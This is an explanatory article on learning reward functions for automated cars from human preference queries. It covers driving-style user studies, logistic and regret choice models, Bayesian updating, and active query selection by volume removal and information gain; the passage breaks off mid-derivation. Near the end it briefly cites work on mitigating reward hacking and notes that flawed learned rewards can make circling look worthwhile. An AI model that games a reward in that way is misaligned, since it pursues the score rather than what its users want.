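# Learning driving reward functions from human queries

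## Why ask people instead of copying their driving

An automated car usually has many safe ways through a traffic situation, and its software needs a rule for choosing among them. One way to get that rule is to have a program show a person two short examples of driving at a time and ask which is better. After enough answers, the program can estimate what that person values. Researchers in robotics and machine learning developed most of this method between 2017 and 2024, as an alternative to the older approach of learning from recordings of human drivers.

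Suppose an automated car on a motorway comes up behind a slow lorry while another car approaches in the faster lane. The automated car can stay behind the lorry or pull out ahead of the approaching car. Each option is a *trajectory*, the car's path over a few seconds, with its positions, speeds and control inputs. A *feature* is a measured property of a trajectory, such as average speed or the smallest gap to any other vehicle. With both features scaled from 0 to 1, and using invented numbers, staying behind has speed 0.4 and gap 0.9, while overtaking has speed 0.9 and gap 0.5.

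A *reward function* is a rule that scores driving, so that a higher score means driving the person wants more. In much of this research it is a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, the Φs are its features, and the *weights* w set how much each feature counts. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on the gap, overtaking scores 0.78 and staying behind scores 0.55. If the weights are swapped, staying behind scores higher, 0.75 to 0.62. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, describes a similar lane change, where the car should slow down and merge behind the approaching vehicle if the passenger puts safety well above speed, but try to merge in front if the passenger prefers speed.

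Once engineers have a reward function, they can compute or train a *policy* that scores well on it. A policy is the program that turns what the car observes into driving actions. The hard part is finding the weights, and the evidence for them comes mainly from demonstrations and queries. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person driving. A *query* is a question about driving behaviour, most often which of two trajectories is better, that a person can answer without driving. If the person in the example answers "stay behind", and makes no mistake, then 0.4w₁ + 0.9w₂ must exceed 0.9w₁ + 0.5w₂, so the weight on the gap is more than 1.25 times the weight on speed.

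### Inferring a reward from recordings

The most direct use of a recording is to train a policy to reproduce it, action for action. Inverse reinforcement learning is less literal. It assumes that the driver was pursuing some reward function, and it looks for weights under which the recorded driving scores at least as well as any alternative. That condition is too weak by itself, because weights of zero satisfy it: every trajectory then ties. A common repair, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, treats the driver as noisy and gives each trajectory the probability

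P(ξ) = exp(w · Φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where w · Φ(ξ) is the weighted sum from before and Z(w) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The learner then searches for the weights that make the recordings most probable. With only two options, the odds of overtaking are exp(R(overtake) − R(stay)), so a driver who overtook on nine occasions out of ten implies a score difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on the assumption that what people do at the wheel is, apart from some noise, what they want from the car.

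One of several reasons to doubt that recordings are enough for driving is that they may not cover every situation a car will face. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, imagine someone who teaches a car to merge by merging in front of a few different vehicles. The car then meets an aggressive driver unlike any in the recordings and causes an accident by following the examples closely. Logs of ordinary driving contain few near-collisions, and nobody can reasonably ask a volunteer to produce some. A query can show a dangerous merge as an animation, without putting anyone at risk.

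Recordings also mix what people wanted to do with what they managed to do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, lists difficult controls and the limits of human cognition among the reasons demonstrations are often poor examples of the behaviour the person had in mind. In the pilot for the driving-style study described below, one participant stopped at an intersection because the simulator's brake was tight and they had pressed it too early. Inverse reinforcement learning would have treated that stop as evidence of how the participant preferred to drive.

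Better equipment would fix the tight brake and more recordings would improve coverage, but neither would help if people do not want to be driven the way they drive.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Earlier work on driving styles mostly assumed that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars and defensive drivers want defensive ones. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with fifteen students who had been driving for about five and a half years on average. Twelve of the students were aged 18 to 24.

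The students came in twice. On the first visit they sat at a table with a steering wheel and pedals, facing a classroom projection screen, and drove a simulated 9.6-mile route containing fourteen tasks such as merging, turning and parking. On the second visit they were passengers. The simulated car performed six of the fourteen tasks, which the researchers had grouped into four tests:

1. The car ahead slows down, which forces a lane change and a merge back.
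2. The same happens while another car approaches fast in the next lane, and the merge back is into steady traffic.
3. The car stops at a red light and then turns left.
4. The car turns right on green without stopping.

In each test the students experienced four driving styles in random order: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own. They weren't told that one of the styles was their own. To hide this, the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out the wobble in the steering, because people in the pilot had recognised their own driving by its quirks. After each ride the students rated comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving, and how much they would like the style for everyday use. The researchers also computed a defensiveness score for every drive from features such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking distance and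 the speed through a turn.

On average, the students preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). They also tended to prefer the style they believed was their own. Depending on the test, 80 to 93% gave their top rating to the style they had judged most like theirs, and the defensiveness of their top-rated style correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs. But 46 to 67% had misidentified their own style, and the defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One student, after riding through a replay of their own lane change, complained, "I felt like we gave a lot of room".

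This result is suggestive, but the study was small. Basu and colleagues report that nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own in at least one test. With four styles and four tests, someone rating at random would do that more than 99 times in 100, so the count is no evidence against a preference for one's own style. The six who did not may even be evidence for it. The shift towards defensive driving supports the paper's argument better, but it was significant only in the second and third tests, and in the first the average choice was more *aggressive* than the students' own driving. The significance test also appears to treat several ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which makes the result look firmer than it is. The researchers point out that the simulator did not move, which may have dulled the sense of speed, and that they found only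 the best of four styles, not each person's ideal style. Basu, who retells the study in a thesis, calls it a "preliminary proof of concept".

Later studies mostly had similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to a replication with better equipment. It used a simulator with a motion platform to drive people along German rural roads in two kinds of weather. Ten of the 42 recruits dropped out with motion sickness. The remaining 32 showed a clear preference for a passive style, and the researchers could not confirm that people like a copy of their own driving. In a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, most respondents wanted a less aggressive version of their own style (Insurance Journal, *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of*, 2021). In *Empirical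 Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, participants settled on automated driving that was slower and smoother than their manual driving, with larger gaps to the car in front.

By contrast, Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), in *Should my car drive as I do?*, had already found that most drivers preferred their own style or a similar one, although everyone disliked small safety margins and hard acceleration. In a related paper, *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, many of the 35 participants liked their own style, though not in every situation, and the great majority also liked certain ready-made styles. Delmas, Camps and colleagues (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, go further and read the literature as converging on the benefits of imitating the driver, an interpretation that is hard to reconcile with the studies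 above.

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) probably has the most informative of the mixed results. Schrum and colleagues built a system that imitates a driver and can then make the imitation more cautious or more aggressive while largely preserving other habits, such as the minimum distance to the car ahead. They tested it on 24 people in a moving simulator, on a two-lane highway with light traffic. More than a quarter preferred the more cautious version to the faithful copy, and more than a fifth preferred the more aggressive one. Conscientious people tended towards caution. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version as more competent and trustworthy than the copy, whereas earlier work had found that aggressive drivers especially liked a defensive car. Schrum and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory, which seems right for a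 sample of 24.

The adjustments people want to their own driving style vary, and this variation matters more to the choice of method than the average preference. Schrum and colleagues' participants wanted adjustments in opposite directions, and Basu and colleagues' participants wanted different adjustments in different manoeuvres. If everybody wanted a car somewhat gentler than themselves, engineers could record people's driving and make it gentler by a fixed amount. But a recording does not show which adjustments a person wants, so engineers have to learn this from the person in some other way.

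Whether people want an automated car to drive as they do is still an open question in 2026. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, still assume that they expect it to. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, call the research inconclusive and try to avoid relying on an answer. Their system controls only the car's speed, and it learns when drivers press a pedal or change the set speed because they dislike what the automation is doing. It does not copy these corrections exactly, since people react late and overcorrect. For pedal corrections, it extends the change back to an earlier point on the road and then uses a speed halfway between the car's original speed and the driver's.

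In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time with a correction in force fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the unadapted system first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The study still improves on much of the earlier work on personalised driving, according to Schwager and colleagues, because it asked people whether they liked the result, while that earlier work measured how closely the car matched a recording.

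Queries only partly solve this problem, because a person comparing two animations on a screen is not being driven either, and might judge a tight merge differently as a passenger.

### What a demonstration still offers

A drawback of queries is that each answer provides little information. A question with two possible answers provides at most one bit, enough to cut a set of equally likely candidates in half. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) candidate reward functions, and fewer if the person sometimes answers wrongly or the questions overlap. A demonstration, by contrast, records an action at every time step, and each action is some evidence about the weights. Basu's thesis notes that learning a reward function can take more than a thousand comparisons when the function is a deep neural network instead of a short list of weights.

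This is the main practical objection to asking people, and much of the research addresses it. Some researchers choose each question to make its answer as informative as possible. Others ask richer questions, or start with a demonstration and refine the result with queries. Developers of large driving policies train directly on thousands of preference pairs (two trajectories for the same scene, one marked as better).

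### The "Driver" test problem

Many researchers have used the same task, called "Driver", to compare ways of asking people questions. It grew out of a simple two-dimensional simulator that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used in 2016 and 2017. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a three-lane highway on which one other car moves from the right lane to the middle lane along a fixed path. The state of the learner's car consists of its two position coordinates, heading and speed. The reward function is a weighted sum of four features.

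| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Lane position | Distance to the centre of the nearest lane |
| Speed | (v − 1)², the squared difference from a reference speed of 1 in the simulator's units |
| Heading | sin θ, where θ is the car's heading angle |
| Distance to the other car | exp(−a² − c·b²), where a and b are the distances across and along the road and c is a constant; large when the cars are close |

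A trajectory in this version lasts 50 time steps and consists of five control actions, each held for ten steps. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022) instead uses 20 steps and adds constraints. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) adds features, such as whether the car finishes in the middle lane.

Driver takes little compute to run, and researchers can check what a method learns against a known answer. In many experiments, no human takes part. The researchers pick the true weights, a program answers queries according to those weights, and the researchers measure how close the learner gets to them. This is a fair test of a learning method but a poor guide to people. For example, *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* draws the true weights from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of the simulated people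 put a positive weight on being close to the other car.

The four features also give a limited description of driving. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) says they are enough to produce a reasonable trajectory but probably cannot fully describe a driver's reward function or distinguish driving styles. In this version of Driver, the other car follows a fixed path whatever the learner's car does, so the results don't show how human drivers would react.

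## How an answer becomes a reward function

In the lorry example, the single answer "stay behind" ruled out every set of weights that made speed too important. That inference is safe only if the person never makes a mistake, but people misread animations, press the wrong button and change their minds. A learner that ruled out weights after every answer could discard the right ones because of a single mistake. Most researchers therefore let each answer make some weights more probable and others less probable, without excluding any.

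To do this, the learner needs a *choice model*, a formula for the probability of each answer, given the person's true reward function. For two trajectories A and B, the usual formula is

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

Here R is the weighted sum of features from before, and β measures how consistently the person answers. Statisticians call this the logistic or Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has a probability of one half, and as the gap grows, the person becomes more likely to choose the higher-scoring trajectory. When β is zero, both answers are equally likely whatever the gap, and as β increases, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring trajectory approaches one, however small the gap.

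### One answer, worked through

Suppose the car is behind the lorry again, and the features are now progress and clearance (the room the car leaves around other vehicles), both scaled from 0 to 1. Overtaking has progress 0.9 and clearance 0.2, while following has progress 0.4 and clearance 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three sets of weights are possible, all equally likely at first, and that β is 5. All these numbers are invented.

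| Candidate | Weights (progress, clearance) | Score for overtaking | Score for following | Probability of answering "overtake" | Belief after the answer "follow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Balanced | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Cautious | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

For the hurried weights, the gap between the scores is 0.76 − 0.48 = 0.28. Multiplying this by 5 gives 1.4, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)) is 0.80, so a hurried person would answer "overtake" four times in five.

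Now the person answers "follow". The learner updates its *belief*, the probability it assigns to each possible reward function after the answers so far, with Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer, given w) × old belief in w

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. The probabilities of "follow" are 0.20, 0.56 and 0.87 for the three candidates. Multiplying each by the old belief of one third and rescaling gives 0.12, 0.34 and 0.53. The cautious weights are now the most probable, but they are only slightly more likely than not to be the right ones.

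The learner can already use this belief to choose a manoeuvre. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a trajectory's expected score is its score under the average weights, which are now about 0.38 for progress and 0.62 for clearance. Under these weights, following scores 0.65 and overtaking scores 0.46, so the learner chooses to follow. Basu's thesis instead uses the single most probable set of weights, which gives the same decision here.

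The learner starts from the new belief when it processes the next answer. If it repeats the question and the person says "follow" again, the belief becomes 0.04, 0.28 and 0.68. If the person says "overtake" instead, it becomes 0.31, 0.48 and 0.22, so the balanced weights are now the most probable. They rate the two options almost equally, so they best explain a person who wavers. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the weights are known, which is doubtful for a repeated question. If the person remembers the earlier answer and gives it again, the learner gets no new information, but its belief still becomes more certain.

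### When there are too many weights to list

Real applications have more features, and the weights can take any value. Basu uses seven features, including closeness to the road edge, a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. Bayes' rule still applies, but rescaling now requires integrating a product of logistic curves over a seven-dimensional space, and no formula gives the integral.

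Researchers get around this by sampling. In the Metropolis algorithm, a common method, a program starts at some set of weights and proposes a small random change. It then computes the ratio of the unscaled belief at the new weights to that at the old ones, so the unknown total cancels out. If the new weights are more probable, the program moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. In the example, after one answer of "follow", the program always accepts a proposed move from balanced to cautious and accepts the reverse move 65% of the time (0.56 / 0.87). In the long run it visits the three candidates in the proportions 0.12, 0.34 and 0.53. With continuous weights, a few hundred or thousand visited points approximate the whole belief.

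*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a log-concave belief over continuous weights in its driving experiments. A log-concave belief has no separate peaks, so a sampler can't get stuck on a minor peak and miss the main one. The logistic model is also log-concave when the reward is a weighted sum. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh also represent the belief with samples in *APReL*, a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, and describe the practice as widespread.

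Sampling becomes impractical when there are very many weights, which is why Bıyık mostly uses simple reward functions. For neural networks, researchers usually look for the one set of weights that best fits the answers instead of computing a full belief. They measure the fit with a *loss*, the average of −ln P(answer), where P(answer) is the model's probability for the answer the person chose. After "follow", the loss is 0.14 for the cautious weights and 1.62 for the hurried ones. A model that gives every answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

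### What comparisons cannot identify

Scale is one property of a reward function that the learner cannot infer from the answers, however many questions it asks. In the choice model, β multiplies the gap between the scores, so doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities. For example, weights of (1.6, 0.4) with β = 2.5 describe the same hurried person as weights of (0.8, 0.2) with β = 5. Researchers therefore fix either β or the overall size of the weights. The best trajectory is the same at any scale, but nobody can tell which of two people cares more by comparing their raw scores.

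A constant added to every score also cancels out of the gap. This is harmless too if the learner only ranks whole trajectories. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that it matters when the reward accrues at every time step and trips can differ in length. Suppose a vehicle gets −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. The best policy is to get there quickly. If we add 2 to every step, each step earns +1 and the best policy is never to arrive. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount from this change, so comparing them can't show which reward function is right. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments, where the standard method performed very badly until they patched it. Many researchers avoid it by giving every episode the same length, as the Driver test problem does.

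Mistakes in people's answers can help the learner work out how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues consider a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth −10. The gamble is worth taking if winning is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. Someone who compares clips of the three outcomes and never errs will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. If they err more often when the scores are close, their error rate also shows how big the gaps are. But the learner can infer the gaps from the errors only if people's errors follow the logistic curve.

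### Do people err in the way the model assumes?

The general shape of the curve is plausible. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, note that a person who is almost indifferent between two trajectories may choose differently on another occasion. The curve is less plausible when one option is much better. The logistic model makes errors on such pairs extremely rare, so a careless click counts as strong evidence for the wrong weights. The loss from that click grows roughly in proportion to the gap in reward between the options, without limit.

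In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) replace this loss with one that levels off, so that no single answer can add more than a fixed amount to it. They prove that labelling errors then leave the best reward function unchanged, even if people err more on similar clips, as long as they are right more than half the time on every pair. The proof applies to a limiting case in which the loss depends only on whether the reward function ranks each pair correctly. Learning in that limit would also make no use of the information about gaps that Knox and colleagues found in people's errors.

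The new loss matched or beat the standard one on three simulated control tasks. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it produced driving styles that Muslimani and colleagues judged more distinct.

Some answers look like errors but reflect a change of mind. Basu describes a passenger whose car slows down to let another vehicle merge. The other driver then drives slowly in front, so at the next merge the passenger would rather speed up and keep the gap closed. Both answers are sincere, but a model with one fixed set of weights can only treat the difference between them as noise. As in the earlier arithmetic, after one "follow" and one "overtake" the learner's best guess would probably be a balanced person, although this passenger was cautious at one moment and hurried at the next.

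### Judging decisions instead of totals

A more basic doubt about the choice model is whether people add up what happens in a clip at all. Knox and colleagues illustrate it with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already about to crash but swerves and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened in it yet. Most people would presumably still say the second shows better driving.

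Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how much worse the behaviour is than the best available, judged by the person's true reward. If the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward the car could still collect from that point on. With invented numbers, let a crash cost 100 and a scrape cost 10. The car heading for the wall starts out safe, with V at 0, collects nothing, and ends with V at −100, so its regret is 100. The swerving car starts with V at −10, because a scrape is the best it can hope for, pays the 10, and ends safe with V at 0. Its regret is 0. The new choice model is the same logistic formula, with minus the regret in place of the total reward.

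The two models agree if both clips start from the same situation and run until the trip is over, and if outcomes are certain. Driving queries usually show only a few seconds, so the models can disagree even when the clips start from the same situation, because they end in different ones. In the lorry example, the overtaking clip ends with open road ahead and the following clip ends behind a lorry. A person may answer "overtake" because of the ten minutes after the clip, while a learner that assumes people compare totals would infer that the person likes quick manoeuvres with little clearance.

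To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues built a simple game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1, a roadblock subtracts $1, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. Online participants learned these values, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

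The regret model predicted the answers better, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the total, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means it gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57% (a geometric average), compared with 54% for the total-reward model. With small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with large sets both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward model, and without them it led to driving that was worse than moving at random.

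The game only loosely resembles driving. It has no other traffic and no speed, and the researchers had taught participants the reward function.

### Why the simpler model often works anyway

Many systems have learned useful behaviour on the assumption that people judge by totals, which is puzzling if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains this by showing that such a system learns an approximation of each action's *optimal advantage*, which is how much the action loses compared with the best one available. The best action in any situation has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one. A car that maximises these numbers as if they were rewards will therefore still choose the best actions.

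This holds exactly only if the learned numbers are exact. If errors push the best action's value above zero in some places, a route that returns to its starting point can have a positive total, so driving in circles looks worthwhile. In driving, an advantage also mixes what the person wants with how traffic behaves on the roads in the clips, because it depends on what happens after the action. If traffic behaves differently elsewhere, the advantages change even though the person's wishes are the same.

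Marklund and Van Roy object to the regret model itself, because it requires people to be right about how the world works. A passenger in a hurry might answer "follow" because they wrongly believe that the lorry is about to turn off. A learner that correctly predicts that the lorry will stay on the road, and assumes that the passenger does too, has to attribute the answer to caution. Marklund and Van Roy suggest scoring a clip by its total reward plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. The learner infers both the reward function and this estimate from the answers, and the estimate can be wrong without distorting the reward function. They prove that this separation works under fairly general assumptions, and show that the method still finds a suitable reward function if people judge clips by total reward alone.

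The extra flexibility requires a lot of data. In a simulation with 25 grid squares and clips of three positions each, Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 comparisons to recover the reward closely. As intended, two simulated people with the same goal but different beliefs about the grid led to the same reward function. No real people took part. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the estimates of the future then cancelled out. Some driving queries could meet this condition, such as whether to brake early or late for the same red light, but a choice between overtaking and following could not, because the two leave the car in different places.

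Researchers can also try to get people to answer more as the preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried this with the delivery game. When they displayed each clip's total reward or its regret, people's answers moved towards whichever measure they saw. Neither number can be displayed for a real car, where the reward is unknown, but the wording of the question is easy to change. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards the total-reward model by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards the regret model, but not significantly. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

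Training had stronger effects, but they did not always carry over to a new game. Ten people who had learned to compare totals in the delivery game still did so in a new game with a spaceship. Ten who had learned to calculate regret were no closer to the regret model in the new game than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired these participants, and note that untrained people were already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

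By 2026 the regret model was an established alternative to the total-reward model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats the two as the mainstream choices, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the regret model to text. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to generate simulated answers, on the grounds that answers based on totals do not match human judgments. *SP3O* (2026) objects that evaluators may be unable to tell how good each action was, and proposes a model between the regret and total-reward models. Work on driving has been slower to change. Muslimani and colleagues, for example, still score each racing clip by its total reward.

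### When the assumed consistency is wrong

Whichever score the learner uses, it also needs a suitable value for β. In the lorry example, suppose the person is really hurried but answers "follow" by mistake. With β set to 5, the belief in the hurried weights falls from 0.33 to 0.12, and two correct answers to the same question make them the most probable again. With β set to 20, the belief falls to 0.002, and recovery takes five correct answers. If β is too low, mistakes change the belief less, but the learner also learns less from correct answers. After ten answers of "overtake" and no mistakes, the belief in the hurried weights is above 0.99 with β at 5, but only 0.80 with β at 1.

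Basu's thesis includes an experiment on this problem that tests feature questions rather than comparisons. Basu's system follows each comparison with a question about which feature mattered most for the choice, and uses a separate consistency value for these answers. In simulation, Basu fixed the assumed value at 2.5 and varied the true one from 0.01, which is close to random, to 30. The system learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone when the feature answers were nearly random, and about as well as it did from perfect answers when they were very consistent. Basu concludes that a cautiously low value is safe, because the true value was about 3.8 in a small pilot study and assuming a lower one did not hurt learning much.

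This result is reassuring about the follow-up question but gives little evidence about β for comparisons. Basu simulated the comparisons without errors in this experiment, so the learner always had reliable information to make up for bad feature answers. A learner that uses only comparisons has no such backup if it overestimates how consistent people are.

The pilot study also suggests that a person's β varies with the type of question they are asked. Basu estimated each participant's weights, then searched for the β that made their answers most probable. The average was 1.6 when people answered only comparisons and 5.65 when each comparison came with a feature question. On a pair where someone with a β of 1.6 picks the better trajectory 61% of the time, someone with a β of 5.65 picks it 83% of the time.

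Only a few people took part, and any error in their estimated weights would have made them look less consistent than they were. Basu suggests that the comparisons in the second group may have been easier because the system had picked pairs that differed in only a few features. Participants also felt that the feature questions helped them compare. If either explanation is right, engineers who measure β with one set of questions cannot assume that the same value will hold for another set.

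## Choosing the next question to learn the most

The overtake-or-follow question is useful because hurried, balanced and cautious people tend to answer it differently. A random pair of trajectories is often less useful. Suppose a program draws a clean overtake, with progress 0.9 and clearance 0.8, and a car driving slowly close behind the lorry, with progress 0.4 and clearance 0.2. The overtake is better on both features, so the three kinds of person would choose it with probabilities of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. After that answer, the learner's belief in each candidate is still about one third.

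The answer to a random question may also be clear from earlier answers, or the two clips may be so alike that the person can only guess. Few people will sit through hundreds of questions, so researchers have the program choose each one based on the answers so far, which they call active learning. This requires a measure of how much the program is likely to learn from a question, and an early and popular measure had a serious flaw.

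### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues applied this measure, volume removal, to driving in 2017. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's doctoral thesis (2017), describes the method in full. "Volume" means the learner's total belief before rescaling, which starts at one. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability of that answer under that candidate, and the total shrinks. The volume removed is the amount lost.

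In the overtake-or-follow example, the probability of "overtake", averaged over the three equally likely candidates, is 0.457. If the person says "overtake", 0.457 of the belief remains and 0.543 is gone. If the person says "follow", the numbers are the other way round. The learner doesn't know which answer it will get, so Sadigh and colleagues choose the query for which the smaller of the two losses is as large as possible:

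maximise min{1 − P(A), 1 − P(B)}

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the current belief. The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Start with all weights up to a fixed overall size equally likely.
2. Draw a sample of weights from the current belief with a Metropolis algorithm.
3. Search for the query that removes the most volume, using the sample to estimate the averages.
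4. Show the person the two trajectories and record the answer.
5. Update the belief, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 was new because it builds queries from scratch, while earlier methods typically picked them from a ready-made collection. The program chooses a starting situation, the movements of the other car, and two sequences of steering and acceleration for the learner's car. It runs these controls through a model of how a car moves, so both trajectories are drivable. The other car moves the same way in both clips. Because a small change in steering produces a small, computable change in the volume removed, the program can improve a query gradually by adjusting the controls.

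This procedure is greedy because it chooses the best next question without considering the ones after it. Planning the best whole sequence is computationally intractable, but Sadigh proves that the greedy method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05, it removes at least 95% as much volume with about three times as many questions. The proof relies on diminishing returns: on average, a question removes no more volume if asked later than if asked earlier.

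The bound assumes that people err exactly as the logistic model predicts and that the program finds the best query. Sadigh acknowledges that the search can get stuck on a mediocre query and that even the best drivable pair may remove little volume.

### The first driving tests

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated person who never made a mistake and had hidden weights for five features: closeness to the road edge, lane keeping, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. Sadigh measured progress by the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. After 200 questions, the belief was concentrated near the true weights.

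The method learned significantly better than two alternatives (p < 0.0001 for both). One alternative took a random traffic situation, drew two sets of weights from the current belief, and showed the best trajectory for each. The other searched a fixed collection of queries for the one that removed the most volume. The significance tests use 2,000 paired measurements. Each run lasted 200 questions, so many measurements probably came from the same runs, and the p-values may be too small. This hardly matters for the first alternative, because the method's advantage over it was so consistent.

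Building queries from scratch helped less consistently than choosing them actively. When Sadigh let the program choose feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that produce them, active choice still helped but building queries did not. Sadigh's explanation is that a fixed collection easily covers a handful of feature differences but only thinly covers the much larger space of trajectories. Larger collections seem to reduce this problem, and several later studies went back to choosing from a fixed set, usually of 500,000 queries.

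Sadigh also tested the method on people. Each participant answered ten questions and then rated three kinds of driving on a seven-point scale: driving optimised for the learned weights, for slightly altered weights, and for heavily altered weights. Participants preferred the driving from the learned weights. However, the method learned very similar weights for most of them, so the study did not show that it could personalise driving. Sadigh attributes this to the limited features and the simulator.

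The study's design may also have contributed. The learner started from the same reference belief for everyone, and ten answers may not have moved it far. If so, people may have liked the learned driving mainly because the reference weights were already sensible.

### Why identical clips look like a perfect question

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query under the volume removal measure, even though its answer can't teach the learner anything.

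With two identical clips, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer therefore halves the learner's belief in every candidate and removes half the volume, the most that any two-option query can remove on average. But because every candidate's weight shrinks by the same factor, rescaling restores the learner's original belief. With K clips, a query can remove at most 1 − 1/K of the volume on average, and K identical clips always reach this maximum.

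Bıyık and colleagues average the volume removed over the two possible answers, where Sadigh takes the smaller amount. For two options this makes no difference to which query wins, because both measures are highest when the average probability of each answer is one half. For the overtake-or-follow query, the average is

0.457 × 0.543 + 0.543 × 0.457 ≈ 0.496

For two identical clips it is 0.500, so the learner should prefer the identical clips.

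The flaw also weakens the convergence bound. A program that always showed identical clips would follow the algorithm exactly, remove half the remaining volume with every question, and satisfy the bound without learning anything about the person.

In practice, the method usually works because the search for the best query is imperfect. The program tends to settle on a query that scores better than similar ones but isn't the best overall. That query is often informative, but it may still be very hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible. Volume removal favours splitting this range in half, so the robot might ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The person can't see the difference, so the answer is nearly random.

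### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues' remedy is to choose the query with the highest *information gain*, which is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. For a question with two possible answers, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when both answers are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain.

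Calculating the uncertainty about the weights directly is awkward, because the weights are continuous and the learner has only a sample of them. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. Dividing both sides of the rule by the old belief gives

P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer)

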